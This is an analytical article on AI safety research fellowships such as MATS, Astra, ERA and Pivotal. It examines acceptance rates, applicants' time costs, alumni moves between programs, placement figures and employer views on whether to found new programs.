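In spring 2026, the reviewer who estimated how many people would finish research fellowships that year found that many of the fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and that many of those accept under 3% of applicants. At least a few governance programs also had empty places despite plenty of applications. The reviewer drew on unpublished research and gave no numbers or names, so the finding may not apply to every program here.

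It probably didn't apply to MATS in summer 2026. Mentors ranked 63 more people than MATS made offers to, and its waiting list was long enough to fill Pivotal's summer cohort twice. MATS lacked places, or at least places with the mentors who wanted those people.

When a program has unfilled places, its acceptance rate can be low even though applicants aren't competing with each other. Suppose a program gets 1,000 applications for 30 places and decides that only 20 applicants are good enough. Its acceptance rate is 2%, but it would have rejected the other 980 even if ten of those 20 had never applied. It is also ten fellows short, so it has a strong reason to compete with other programs for the 20.

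So the same figures are consistent with both applicants competing for scarce places and programs competing for scarce applicants. Empty places suggest that programs are competing for applicants at least to some extent, but a place could also be empty because a fellow withdrew too late to be replaced. In programs that select by mentor, a place may also stay empty because a mentor likes none of their applicants, even if good people applied to other mentors.

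Whether programs should fill these places depends on how well they can identify applicants who are good enough, and MATS's records suggest they can't do this very well. Across three cohorts, applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterward. The information in the applications as a whole explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures cover only people MATS admitted, and the applications may better distinguish them from the people it rejected, whom mentors never rated.

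The scoring system seemed to identify very weak applications, since mentors ranked almost nobody near the bottom of the group that reached them. It was less reliable higher up. MATS sent 14 people to the third stage because of their coding test results instead of their overall scores, and mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way. The samples are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but a program with ten empty places could probably find a few people its mentors would be glad to have among several hundred rejected applicants.

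## Applicants' accounts: what applying to several programs costs

One applicant spent about 60 hours on seven applications, most of them for the winter 2026 round, and wrote up the time and result for each. The applicant had done a summer internship testing AI systems for weaknesses and had published a paper outside AI safety. Four of the applications were for in-person fellowships, two were for SPAR and MARS, which are unpaid and mostly online, and one was for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

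| Program | Hours | What took the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | General form 4, essays for streams 13, coding test 2, work test 3 | Rejection |
| Astra | 15.5 | Form 3, work tests 7, research assessment 5, interview 0.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Application 8, interviews 1 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Form 2, coding test 2 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Form 2, interviews 1.5 | Offer |
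| MARS | 3 | Form 1, project questions 2 | Rejection in the second round |
| CHAI | 3 | Form 1, coding test 2 | No decision yet |

MATS took the most time and rejected the applicant despite a perfect score on its coding test. ERA made an offer after only a form, a recorded interview and an hour's conversation. The applicant liked ERA's process best because the abstract questions in its interviews made them think harder about their own views.

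The Astra application would have taken the applicant two hours longer if Constellation hadn't accepted the coding score from MATS. Constellation also reused the references, which saved the referees some work. The applicant reused answers from MATS's general form for other programs, but the essays for particular streams took three times as long as that form and were much harder to reuse.

### The same people at several programs

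A second applicant decided in July 2025 to leave a job in South Africa for AI safety, and applied to all seven fellowships then open, including Astra, ERA, MARS, MATS, Pivotal and SPAR. Several rejected the applicant before MATS made an offer in mid-November, about six weeks before the applicant had to leave the country.

This applicant's main complaint was about deadlines. A week was enough to complete the second round for one program, but not for several at once. Spending 20 minutes reading about each of ten mentors takes over three hours, before any writing. The applicant expected strong candidates to skip a less prestigious program if its deadline coincided with a better-known one's. If that is right, programs compete for applicants' free time well before they compete over offers, and people with full-time jobs are the most likely to drop out.

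*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) describes spending 35 to 40 hours on MATS's autumn 2026 round alone. The writer answered 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words, and eight streams rejected the application. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer and wanted an answer within days, so the writer hurriedly gave up a place in a master's program. The writer now recommends applying to three to five streams and thinks a similar applicant could finish in about 24 hours of work.

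Astra had already rejected this person, and so had OpenAI's own fellowship, a few months before OpenAI researchers chose them through MATS. Astra and MATS also disagreed about the first applicant, whom only Astra accepted. The projects and competitors differed each time, so neither decision was necessarily a mistake. When programs disagree this much about individuals, fewer people hold several offers at once, so programs lose fewer of their chosen fellows to each other than the overlap in their applicants would suggest.

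Repeated screening wastes time when two programs ask the same questions, but it has some value because it gives applicants a second judgment from someone with different preferences. If the programs had made a single shared decision, the person OpenAI's researchers eventually picked might have been rejected by May.

### Pivotal's calculator

In late 2025 Pivotal published a calculator for deciding whether to apply, because it worried that low acceptance rates were putting off promising people. It treats an application as a bet with an expected value (EV), the average gain if the person could make the same bet many times:

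EV = P × (stipend and benefits + intangible value − value of the alternative) + information value − cost of applying

P is the applicant's estimate of their chance of an offer. Intangible value covers contacts, career prospects and the good the research might do. The alternative is whatever the person would otherwise earn or achieve during the fellowship. Information value is what someone learns from applying, even if they fail, and Pivotal sets it at £10. The cost is the hours spent applying times the value of an hour.

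Pivotal's first example is an undergraduate who sees the fellowship as a stretch and puts the chance of an offer at 2%. The stipend and benefits are worth £7,500 and the intangible value is £8,000, but the undergraduate would give up £3,000 from part-time work, so an offer is worth £12,500. Applying takes four hours, valued at £20 each, so the expected gain from applying is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180. Applying would still be barely worthwhile if the chance were 0.6%.

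The second example is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of an offer, who values the intangibles at £10,000 but would give up £16,000 in salary. An offer is worth £1,500 to this applicant. Three hours of work on the application, at £60 an hour, cost £180, so the expected value of applying is 0.10 × £1,500 + £10 − £180 = −£20. Cutting the application to two hours would raise it to +£40. A senior fellowship, which pays £2,000 more, would raise it to +£180 even if the application still took three hours.

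Small changes in the guesses can reverse the professional's result. Raising the intangible value from £10,000 to £10,200 brings it to zero, and nobody can estimate the value of a career change that precisely. Pivotal thinks the intangibles are the largest part of a fellowship's value and very hard to estimate, but it expects applicants to find their own chance of an offer even harder to judge. Its final advice favors applying, because it tells people who dislike a negative result to follow their instincts and apply, and people who doubt a positive one to trust the numbers.

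### When the alternative is another application

A reader whose discouragement had helped prompt the post replied that many applicants already submit as many applications as they have energy for, so four hours spent on Pivotal come out of the time for another program rather than out of leisure. The reader also suspected that the odds are very uneven, with a few people having a good chance and most having almost none. The reader added that people who apply to programs with better odds are more likely to get interviews, which teach them more than form rejections do, and to have several offers to compare at once, and are less likely to be demoralized by constant rejection.

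Pivotal answered that the value people put on their time already covers most of this. Someone who hates applying could price an hour at £200, and someone who enjoys it could use £5. Pivotal thought what a person would otherwise do during the fellowship mattered much more, because the fellowship takes more than 100 times as many hours as the application. It agreed that the alternative has intangible value too, and considered adding a note to say so.

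Pivotal's answer is formally right, but it makes the calculator much harder to use, because pricing an applicant's time requires first estimating the odds and benefits of every other program. The undergraduate's four hours bring in £260 before costs, or £65 an hour. If another application would bring in £100 an hour, the undergraduate's time should be priced at £100 an hour, and the result for Pivotal falls from £180 to −£140.

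An offer is also worth less to someone who has others. The first applicant's ERA offer was useful as a backup until Astra made an offer too, after which it had no value. Pivotal warns that its calculator doesn't account for this, because the calculation assumes that the fellowship would be the person's best option.

For summer 2026, Pivotal Research cut the application section for each mentor to 15–30 minutes, where some had taken up to 90, and said its calculator had shown how much application time mattered. Constellation estimated that the first form for Astra's strategy and governance stream would take about 30 minutes. Short first forms help applicants most when programs reject most of them early.

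### Good bets that waste time in total

The calculator counts only the applicant's own gains and losses. When the undergraduate wins a place, someone else usually misses out, so most of the £250 in expected benefit is another applicant's loss. The field gains only to the extent that the undergraduate would be a better fellow than the person displaced, or would fill a place that would otherwise stay empty.

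If 800 people each spend three hours applying for 25 places, they spend 2,400 hours in total, or 96 hours per place. Each of them could still be right to apply. If a random half had not applied, the program would still have filled its places and applicants would have saved 1,200 hours, but the program would probably have missed some of its best fellows. The extra applications are wasteful only if the better selection they allow is worth less than the time they take.

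Later stages can take just as much time. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) covers 87 people who completed a five-hour take-home test for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly in summer 2026. Six of them received offers. Together, the 87 spent 435 hours on the test, or about 73 hours per offer. The shared test still took applicants less time than a separate one for each company would have.

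Programs bear little of this burden, and one very good extra applicant can be worth a lot to them. AnonSoothsayer, an anonymous commenter, accuses employers and fellowships of encouraging doubtful people to apply to make their acceptance rates look impressive, but gives no evidence for that motive. Programs would have reason to encourage unlikely candidates even if they didn't care about prestige, because they can't tell in advance which ones will turn out well. The complaint about wasted hours holds whatever the motive, and clearer minimum requirements would help.

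Some people spend months applying. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is a first-person account by someone who began moving into AI safety in March 2025 and prioritized applications for about seven months. The writer now advises people in that position who have savings and can motivate themselves to start doing useful work without waiting for a program to accept them.

### Proposals to share the screening

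The easiest remedy is for programs to suggest a next step in their rejection letters, as several already do. MATS and Constellation include long lists of resources, and ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. Almost half of the letters in one collection recommended BlueDot, which also runs introductory courses, but that is little help to applicants who have already taken such courses. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* (2026) offers two free templates, one for near-misses and one for applicants who need much more preparation. The Lisbon AI Safety Hub planned to use them for its own fellowship. Sorting applicants into the two groups takes reviewers' time, and detailed feedback can carry legal risks for an employer.

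Under a referral system, a program would pass applicants it narrowly rejected to another program, which could interview them without a new first round. Pivotal has mentioned referrals as an occasional benefit of applying, and it sent some people toward ERA in 2025, but a regular exchange would need more trust between programs. Reviewers may also not know which other programs would suit an applicant, since people tailor their answers to each program. When deadlines fall within two weeks of each other, a referral after a November rejection comes too late for the other programs' January cohorts unless they hold places open.

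The applicant from South Africa proposed letters of recommendation as a more formal version. A program would write to a strong rejected candidate explaining what it liked, what weaknesses it saw and why it had no place for them, and would ask other programs to fast-track them. These letters take much longer to write than a standard email. They are of little use until other programs agree to act on them, so the applicant thought MATS, Astra or Anthropic would have to start. There is no sign that any of them had done so by late 2026.

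MATS's records give some reason to be cautious about trusting another program's judgment. Among the 87 people who took the joint test, MATS's overall score had almost no correlation with the test result (0.05). A strong correlation was less likely because all 87 had already passed several cuts. But a referral system would have the same problem, because applicants who narrowly miss a place have also passed several cuts. MATS concluded that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy".

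A common application would save more time, at least for applicants. A recruiter surveyed several dozen organizations about a common application for jobs and found that about 20 would use it for operations roles. The recruiter estimated that a version with shared vetting would save employers 500 to 1,350 hours a year, less than it would take to run. That estimate leaves out the time applicants would save, which is the main reason for having a common application. Employers still wanted their own application rounds and worried about relying on one vetting service.

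A shared database is the proposal closest to adoption. Kairos, the organization behind SPAR, has been piloting one called Talent Commons. According to *Head of Talent Operations*, a Kairos job notice from May 2026, the new hire would lead the project and bring in partner organizations. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. As of September the database was not publicly available, and there is no evidence yet that the main in-person fellowships use it to choose fellows. Coefficient Giving also funds most of those programs and could encourage them to join.

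The risk to privacy depends on what such a database contains. An anonymous applicant with 18 rejections was happy for organizations to share a résumé for up to a year, but not test results or evaluations, fearing that one bad performance would count against every later application. Summer mathematics programs offer a modest compromise. Applicants can tick a box to share basic information, and programs that might suit them can then get in touch, according to the Summer Mathematics Programs Consortium's *Applicant Referrals*. Ticking the box does not affect admission. A similar box would do little to reduce repeated testing, but it could help good applicants learn about programs they had missed.

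### How much a few accounts can show

All three main accounts come from people who eventually got a place, and two of the writers wanted to help others do the same. People who gave up after several rejections have less reason to publish how many hours they spent applying. The anonymous applicant wrote after 18 rejections, but later reported about nine more rejections and three acceptances. All three applicants sought technical research places, and someone applying to governance programs would face different tests.

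The hours are mostly estimates from memory. A 2024 MATS applicant who used a time tracker recorded 31 hours, which falls between the two detailed MATS estimates, but this person had unusually many interviews and received offers from five mentors. The figures are believable for people who get far in the process but too high for the many who are rejected after the first form.

The accounts are weakest as evidence of how many applicants the programs share. All three people applied to both MATS and Astra, but someone who applied to only one program would be unlikely to write a comparison. Programs could measure the overlap by asking on their application forms where else people are applying and promising that the answer won't affect selection.

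## Alumni records: how fellows move between programs and into jobs

About one in five AI safety fellows has done more than one fellowship, according to the largest collection of alumni records. Its compiler chose nine programs that seemed able to lead straight to a job, then manually reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles that listed at least one of them. The programs were MATS, ERA, Pivotal, GovAI, PIBBSS, Apart Labs (which runs research projects), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, a think tank), Talos Network (which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe) and Tarbell (which trains journalists).

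Of the 647 people, 139 had done another fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done fellowships both before and after.

| Program | Another fellowship after | Another fellowship before | Either or both | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 20.2% (17) | 9.5% (8) | 29.8% (25) | 84 |
| Talos | 19.4% (12) | 17.7% (11) | 32.3% (20) | 62 |
| Apart Labs | 17.3% (9) | 11.5% (6) | 21.2% (11) | 52 |
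| Pivotal | 14.9% (10) | 11.9% (8) | 25.4% (17) | 67 |
| GovAI | 10.2% (12) | 12.7% (15) | 20.3% (24) | 118 |
| PIBBSS | 9.7% (3) | 16.1% (5) | 25.8% (8) | 31 |
| MATS | 6.9% (15) | 15.1% (33) | 20.6% (45) | 218 |
| IAPS | 0 | 33.3% (4) | 33.3% (4) | 12 |
| Tarbell | 0 | 4.8% (1) | 4.8% (1) | 21 |
| All | 11.1% (72) | 12.4% (80) | 21.5% (139) | 647 |

### Does ERA feed the other programs?

ERA's alumni were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterward as to have done one before. The reverse was true at MATS, and Pivotal's numbers were nearly even. The compiler concluded that ERA is something of a feeder for other programs, which was surprising because ERA is about as hard to get into as most of them. Someone who had applied to several of these programs similarly thought that MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA, Pivotal or Talos.

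The evidence is stronger for MATS than for ERA. If each of ERA's 25 people had been equally likely to do the other fellowship before or after ERA, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 17 would happen about one time in nine. For MATS, leaving out the three people who did both, the equivalent chance is less than one in a hundred.

But MATS mostly comes after a different kind of program. Its strongest links are with SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). SPAR and AI Safety Camp are part-time and mostly online, and ARENA is a short course in machine learning for safety research. Only six people moved between MATS and ERA. Even if all six went from ERA to MATS, they would be 7% of the ERA alumni in the data and under 3% of the MATS alumni. The link between Pivotal and MATS isn't among the ten strongest, so at most four people moved between them.

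ERA's strongest link is with GovAI, with which it shares 13 people. GovAI also shares nine people with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. If ERA fellows do go on to other programs, those are probably other governance fellowships. But the published link counts don't give the direction of the moves, so some of the 13 may have gone from GovAI to ERA.

The compiler also seems to have counted many people who did two of the nine programs under only one of them. Nine people moved between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the IAPS alumni in the table had done any other fellowship. If people who went from ERA to GovAI were mostly counted under ERA, they raised ERA's "after" figure without raising GovAI's "before" figure, which would make ERA look more like a feeder than it is.

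MATS's low "after" figure also has a simpler explanation, which is that many fellows stay in the program longer. By spring 2026, MATS said that over 80% of fellows received an extension. A MATS fellow may therefore be busy for more than a year, while an ERA fellow can start another program after ten weeks. The data also include people who were still in their program when the compiler checked, so they hadn't yet had a chance to do another.

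### A next step or a second try

If fellows use ERA to become good enough for GovAI or MATS, the programs are partly complements. The later program gets better applicants because of the earlier one, and might suffer if the earlier one closed. If fellows instead do a second program at the same level because they haven't found a job, the programs are closer to substitutes, and the place in the second program might have done more for someone new.

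The compiler thought it inefficient that over 10% of fellows did another fellowship after one that was supposed to lead to a job. One reader disagreed, arguing that fellowships provide money and mentorship during a career change, and that some people need six months of this support while others need three. Another reader, who had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, compared repeat fellows to students who do several internships before they graduate.

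Doing two fellowships often takes less time than doing one. Ten weeks at ERA and three months at GovAI come to a little over five months, while a MATS fellow who takes an extension stays for nine to fifteen months. MATS therefore keeps many of its fellows in training for longer than the people the compiler was worried about.

It would still matter why people come back. One reader wondered how many do a second fellowship mainly for the money and would do just as well with a grant. A grant would free their place and mentor for someone else.

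When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A second fellowship could add to all of these, but it would probably strengthen a résumé less than the first did, so someone who lacks skills has a better reason to do another program than someone who lacks credentials.

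The records can't show how often people choose one program over another. A person who turned down Pivotal for MATS looks the same on LinkedIn as a MATS fellow who never considered it. Nearly four-fifths of the people in the data list only one fellowship, and any of them might have had several offers. Movement between programs is evidence that they can be complements, but programs may still compete even when no fellows move between them.

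### Who is missing from the data

The compiler estimated that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, which fits the programs' own totals. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives a total of 446 fellows, about twice the 218 in the data.

The missing people probably differ from the rest, since someone who has left AI safety has less reason to list a fellowship in it, and a senior researcher may have removed an old one. The compiler also suspected that people are less likely to list easier programs than prestigious ones. When MATS fellows leave out an earlier course or part-time program, MATS's "before" figure falls, so fellows may have had more preparation before MATS than the table suggests.

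Astra and LASR Labs are not among the nine programs, but fellows' public biographies fill a little of that gap. Of the 24 biographies in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, four mention another fellowship: two list Talos, one lists the Institute for Law and AI, and one lists both LASR and MATS. Of the 26 in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, one mentions another fellowship, at IAPS. In total, five of the 50 biographies (10%) mention another fellowship, almost the same as ERA's 9.5% in the LinkedIn data.

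The match is less close than it looks, because the LinkedIn data appear to count programs like SPAR and ARENA as fellowships. Another seven of the 50 ERA fellows mention a part-time program or a course, and including them raises the share to 24%. Either recent ERA fellows arrive with more preparation than earlier ones, or people mention things in a biography that they leave off LinkedIn. In both cases, ERA is less often a first step than the table suggests.

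The fellow who came to ERA after both LASR and MATS is a single case, but it doesn't fit the idea of a ladder with MATS near the top. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes similar cases. Five of its 28 biographies mention another AI safety fellowship, and two of those five people had been at MATS. One of the two has more than 20 years of experience in national security and foreign policy, and was hardly moving up from a junior program to a senior one. For people like this, a second fellowship may be a way to learn a different subject or meet different people.

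None of the 78 biographies mentions Astra, but this means little because only its small first cohort had finished by the start of 2026. If Astra attracts the fellowship alumni it wants for its strategy and governance stream, later records should contain more moves between programs.

### The programs' own placement figures

Most programs say something about where their alumni work, but they count different people and different outcomes.

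| Program | Published outcome | People covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort, about 20 planned | A full-time AI safety role now |
| LASR Labs | 90% | "Previous cohorts"; number not given | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS | 80%, later 75% | Alumni from before 2025, later from before 2026 | Working in the field now |
| Pivotal | List of employers | 129 alumni | Jobs, PhDs, new organizations and other fellowships |
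| ERA | 27 selected alumni | More than 200 fellows | Working to reduce risks from frontier AI |

Astra's figure has two versions. Constellation's covers the jobs people have now, while *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd* claims that 80% landed full-time roles after the program. A person who found a job in 2024 and left the field a year later would count in the second version but not the first. In a cohort of 20, one person changes the result by five percentage points.

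LASR Labs uses the looser wording that alumni have "gone on to work in AI safety/security". It adds that many are doing safety research in PhD programs, but doesn't say whether the 90% includes them. It gave the same 90% in its previous call, before its winter 2026 cohort had finished. The share may have stayed the same, or LASR may not have updated it. It is also unclear whether the unpaid 2023 program counts as one of the previous cohorts.

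MATS gives the clearest account of whom it counted. The 80% figure it published in spring 2026 covered alumni who had finished before 2025. MATS has since replaced it with 75%, which covers alumni who finished before 2026. The newer alumni could account for the whole drop, without any older alumni leaving the field. If a third of the larger group finished in 2025 and the older alumni were still at 80%, a rate of 65% among the newer ones would give 75% overall. Some of the newer alumni had probably not found their first job yet.

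Other outcomes also depend heavily on how long ago fellows finished. In MATS's 2025 survey, about 74% of respondents from the summer 2024 cohort had published something since the program, compared with 36% from summer 2025. A program with mostly recent alumni will look worse on any such measure, even if it trains people equally well.

Pivotal doesn't publish a percentage, but it lists UK AISI, GovAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller organizations as places where its alumni have gone to work. The same list includes Anthropic's fellowship. In an earlier call, Pivotal also mentioned fellowships at MATS, IAPS and GovAI as outcomes. Including fellowships is reasonable if Pivotal prepares people for those programs, but it means further training counts as a success alongside a permanent job.

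ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people, fewer than one in seven of its fellows. Four are at GovAI and three at UK AISI. ERA chose them because they work on risks from frontier AI, so the list can't show what a typical fellow does next. It is also partly out of date, since it places one alum at GovAI while a longer profile on the same page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

### How far definitions can move a placement rate

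Suppose a cohort has 20 fellows. Two years later, 12 have jobs in AI safety, three are doing safety research in a PhD, two are in another fellowship, one has left a safety job for something else, and two never entered the field. The program could report a placement rate of 60% if it counted only current safety jobs. Including the PhDs would raise the rate to 75%, adding the other fellowships would raise it to 85%, and adding the fellow who left would raise it to 90%. This 30-point range is larger than the gap between LASR's 90% and MATS's 75%, so the published figures give no reason to rank one program above the other.

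People also disagree about which jobs count as AI safety. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", which means making AI systems more powerful. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them combining it with alignment work. The third was at def/acc, a startup incubator, and described the work as building companies that would help AI safety. ERA lists an alum at the same incubator among those reducing risks from frontier AI.

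Roughly 80% of alumni across the nine programs work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, according to an estimate from LinkedIn data. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. This is the only estimate that applies one standard to several programs, but its compiler used AI tools and quick personal judgments, without a formal definition, and considers the result only a rough indication. The 80% figure is probably too high because people who leave the field are harder to find.

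MATS's survey has a similar bias because satisfied alumni are more likely to answer, and MATS treats the results as an upper limit. Even as upper limits, the employment figures are hard to believe. Added up across cohorts, they come to 95% of 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Many people would have to count in both groups, and the second figure doesn't fit the finding that most alumni in the field work at nonprofits.

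### Jobs that fellows would have found anyway

Even a carefully defined placement rate includes people who didn't need the program to get a job in AI safety. Among ERA's winter 2026 fellows, one works on safeguards at Anthropic and another works at UK AISI, according to their biographies. If they are still there in two years, they will count as working in AI safety after ERA, though ERA may have had nothing to do with their jobs.

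Programs that choose more experienced people will tend to have higher placement rates for the same reason. Anthropic's figure for the fellows it hires itself avoids some of the definition problems, but it also depends on how experienced the fellows were when they were chosen.

Several program leaders told the compiler that they want to know how many alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship. MATS could estimate this by tracking the 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Mentors had ranked them, so they were probably not much weaker than the last people who got offers. If MATS looked up both its fellows and the people it never admitted in 2028, and found 75% of the fellows and 60% of the others working in AI safety, the program's contribution would be closer to 15 percentage points than to 75. Some people on the waiting list will have gone to Astra, LASR or Pivotal by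 then, and counting them would also show how often another program can take MATS's place.

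## Employer interviews and the dispute over founding more programs

In late 2025, John Teichman held 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and wrote up the results. Alumni records list people who found jobs, but employers also know whom they turned down and why.

MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose a mix of funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical safety, so the comments on governance come from a smaller sample. MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many people held a view.

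### What employers told MATS

Employers' main complaint was that they had too few senior researchers to supervise the many talented juniors entering the field. Suppose a research lead can supervise three juniors well. A fourth would take time from the other three, so the lead waits for someone who can work alone, even with money to hire a beginner. When many organizations do this, capable beginners stay out of the field, including some who would have become the next supervisors.

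When a bad hire would do serious damage, employers want to hear from someone who has worked with the candidate. According to MATS, they learn more from a trusted researcher's recommendation than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Mentors' references therefore give established programs an advantage. A new program could teach the same skills as MATS, but its fellows would leave with weaker references if employers didn't know its mentors. To match MATS, it would have to compete with other programs for mentors whom employers already trust.

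Some larger organizations had the opposite problem: their senior staff were free to supervise, but internal limits restricted hiring. The AI companies also have safety jobs that fellowships hardly prepare people for. Their implementation staff build safety measures into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can learn this work outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers.

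The shortage of supervisors can exist even though MATS rejects most people who offer to mentor, because mentoring takes about an hour a week for a few months, whereas an employer has to supervise a junior all year. Many people could probably mentor without being ready to run a team.

Employers disagreed about how long they needed to judge a fellow. Some thought three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. MATS's extension and Pivotal's move to 15 weeks suit employers who want more time to assess fellows, and none of the main programs has moved toward four weeks.

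Employers also asked that mentors write a standard evaluation of each departing fellow, covering speed, communication, independence and "research taste", the ability to recognize promising questions. This would take little effort. If several programs used the same form, smaller programs could benefit most, because employers could compare their fellows with MATS's.

MATS sorts people in the field into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, Connectors create new lines of research, and Amplifiers help others work by managing projects or turning research into policy. Technical employers mostly want Iterators now, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments.

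The employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, whereas juniors often accept it. If the employers are right, a fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments is training them for jobs that may soon disappear. The forecast is now a year old. MATS published a similar report in 2024. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked but thought they were right in direction.

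MATS benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs, and it asked for donations at the end of the report. The complaint about three-month projects and the forecast of less demand for juniors serve MATS's interests less, which makes them more believable. Ryan Kidd, who helped direct and edit the report, also takes a side in the dispute over new programs.

### Unfilled jobs and experienced applicants

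*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 25 interviews that offer a partial check on those MATS held. Eighteen were with professionals trying to enter the field, who had 15 years of experience on average, and seven were with leaders of organizations and people who work on recruitment. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article by the same interviewers, so the group may overrepresent people frustrated with hiring.

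Employers in these interviews described receiving hundreds of applications for a single job, including 670 for one special projects position. Yet jobs stayed open for months, and some organizations would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, more than they would expect for a higher position in another industry.

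This fits what MATS heard about selectivity, but it suggests that employers create part of the shortage of senior people. Three organizations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described screening for values with questions about which events or programs applicants had attended, which favored those who already knew the AI safety community. A reader with more than 20 years in public health had heard several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI work.

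Some of the caution is reasonable. One organization found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. The professionals also came from fields such as policy, law, consulting and communications, and few could have supervised a machine learning project, so their difficulties are better evidence about management and policy jobs than about the supply of senior researchers.

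### Zurek's review

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and found plenty of young technical researchers but too few experienced people to mentor them. Zurek thought new programs would still do a lot of good if they recruited more senior people or trained people for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

Research management is one such job, because a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Information security is another. Nearly half the jobs that AI companies had posted on one specialist job board required it, but very few programs teach it. Zurek was least sure about governance, because there is little recent evidence on what employers want. Many governance jobs also depend on citizenship, or on living in Washington or Brussels. A fellowship can't change someone's citizenship and may not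 help them much with relocating.

Zurek's agreement with MATS about senior researchers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the review relies on Teichman's interviews for much of its account of technical hiring, though it also cites research by BlueDot. Zurek warns that the review draws heavily on Kidd and MATS, except in the part on grantmaking. Kidd also commented on a draft. Zurek had been in the field for four months, as an Astra fellow, and asked more experienced people for corrections.

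Readers objected to other parts. One said discussions of talent usually mean people in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, and ignore most of the world. Another disputed the claim that almost nobody outside the AI safety community has experience in field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting the people who work in a field. Environmental and labor movements have done field-building for decades. Zurek replied that people with this experience exist but there is no obvious place to recruit them.

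Zurek promised a separate study of fellowships, including their acceptance rates and unfilled places, and later hoped to publish more numbers within weeks. There was no sign of the study by October 2026.

### New programs or bigger ones?

Tilman Räuker of Pivotal argues that the field should focus on creating new programs because many people who could contribute would never apply to MATS or Astra, even if both grew ambitiously. Some don't want to move, can't accept the financial risk, or want a different time commitment. Others decide that a program isn't meant for people like them, and making it larger probably wouldn't change their minds. Räuker thinks narrower programs could reach this last group especially, and suggests trying them with consultants, historians, quantitative traders and open-source programmers, among others.

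This argument depends on there being many capable people who don't apply now but would apply to a more suitable program. Räuker admits that nobody knows how many there are. People who already worry about AI might apply to any good program, and an older program's reputation might attract more of the people who don't than a tailored design would. The MATS interviews can't settle this, because employers don't meet people who never apply. The 18 professionals show that people from other careers want to enter the field, but they had all decided to try anyway.

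The interviews support a narrower argument for founding new programs. Governance employers want people who understand how government works from the inside, and a program designed for civil servants might recruit them more easily than one designed for machine learning researchers.

One critic accepted that a wider variety of fellowships would attract a wider variety of people, but said this didn't show that new programs should be the priority. If the same money could pay for either 15 more places at an existing program or a new program with eight, the new program would be better only if its eight fellows added more to the field than the other 15. If four of the eight would have gone to MATS anyway, the remaining four alone would have to justify the new program's cost. Räuker doesn't make this comparison, though he counts expanding existing programs as part of the field's growth.

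Existing programs can also broaden, as MATS did in autumn 2026 with its track for founders and field-builders. According to Zurek, Constellation instead dropped Astra's field-building track, which had only two fellows in the first half of 2026, and started a separate program with Kairos, the Generator Residency. The two organizations tried different answers to Räuker's question at about the same time, so their results could be worth comparing in a year or two.

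Another critic said that the limit is the number of paid jobs. The critic argued that the field is short of money, so many extra fellows would find no work in AI safety, lose most of what they had learned and perhaps leave the field. The interviews support the claim that junior jobs are scarce, but MATS heard that a lack of supervisors holds back hiring even where there is funding, which suggests a different cause.

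If a lack of money limits hiring, every additional fellow increases the competition for jobs. If a shortage of supervisors limits it, a program that helps experienced people become supervisors could create jobs for others. The critic's objection is therefore much stronger against another program for beginners than against one for senior people. Roughly 80% of known alumni work in the field, which suggests that most past training wasn't wasted, but the next few hundred fellows may have a harder time finding work.

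Funding may also be short partly because there are too few grantmakers. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and they sometimes leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them.

### Founders and supervisors

Ryan Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with founders of organizations and programs. A founder can recruit, train and employ many others, so discouraging one good founder may harm the field more than losing one good researcher. Kidd discloses an obvious conflict of interest as the leader of such an organization, and describes the post as a lot of "hot takes".

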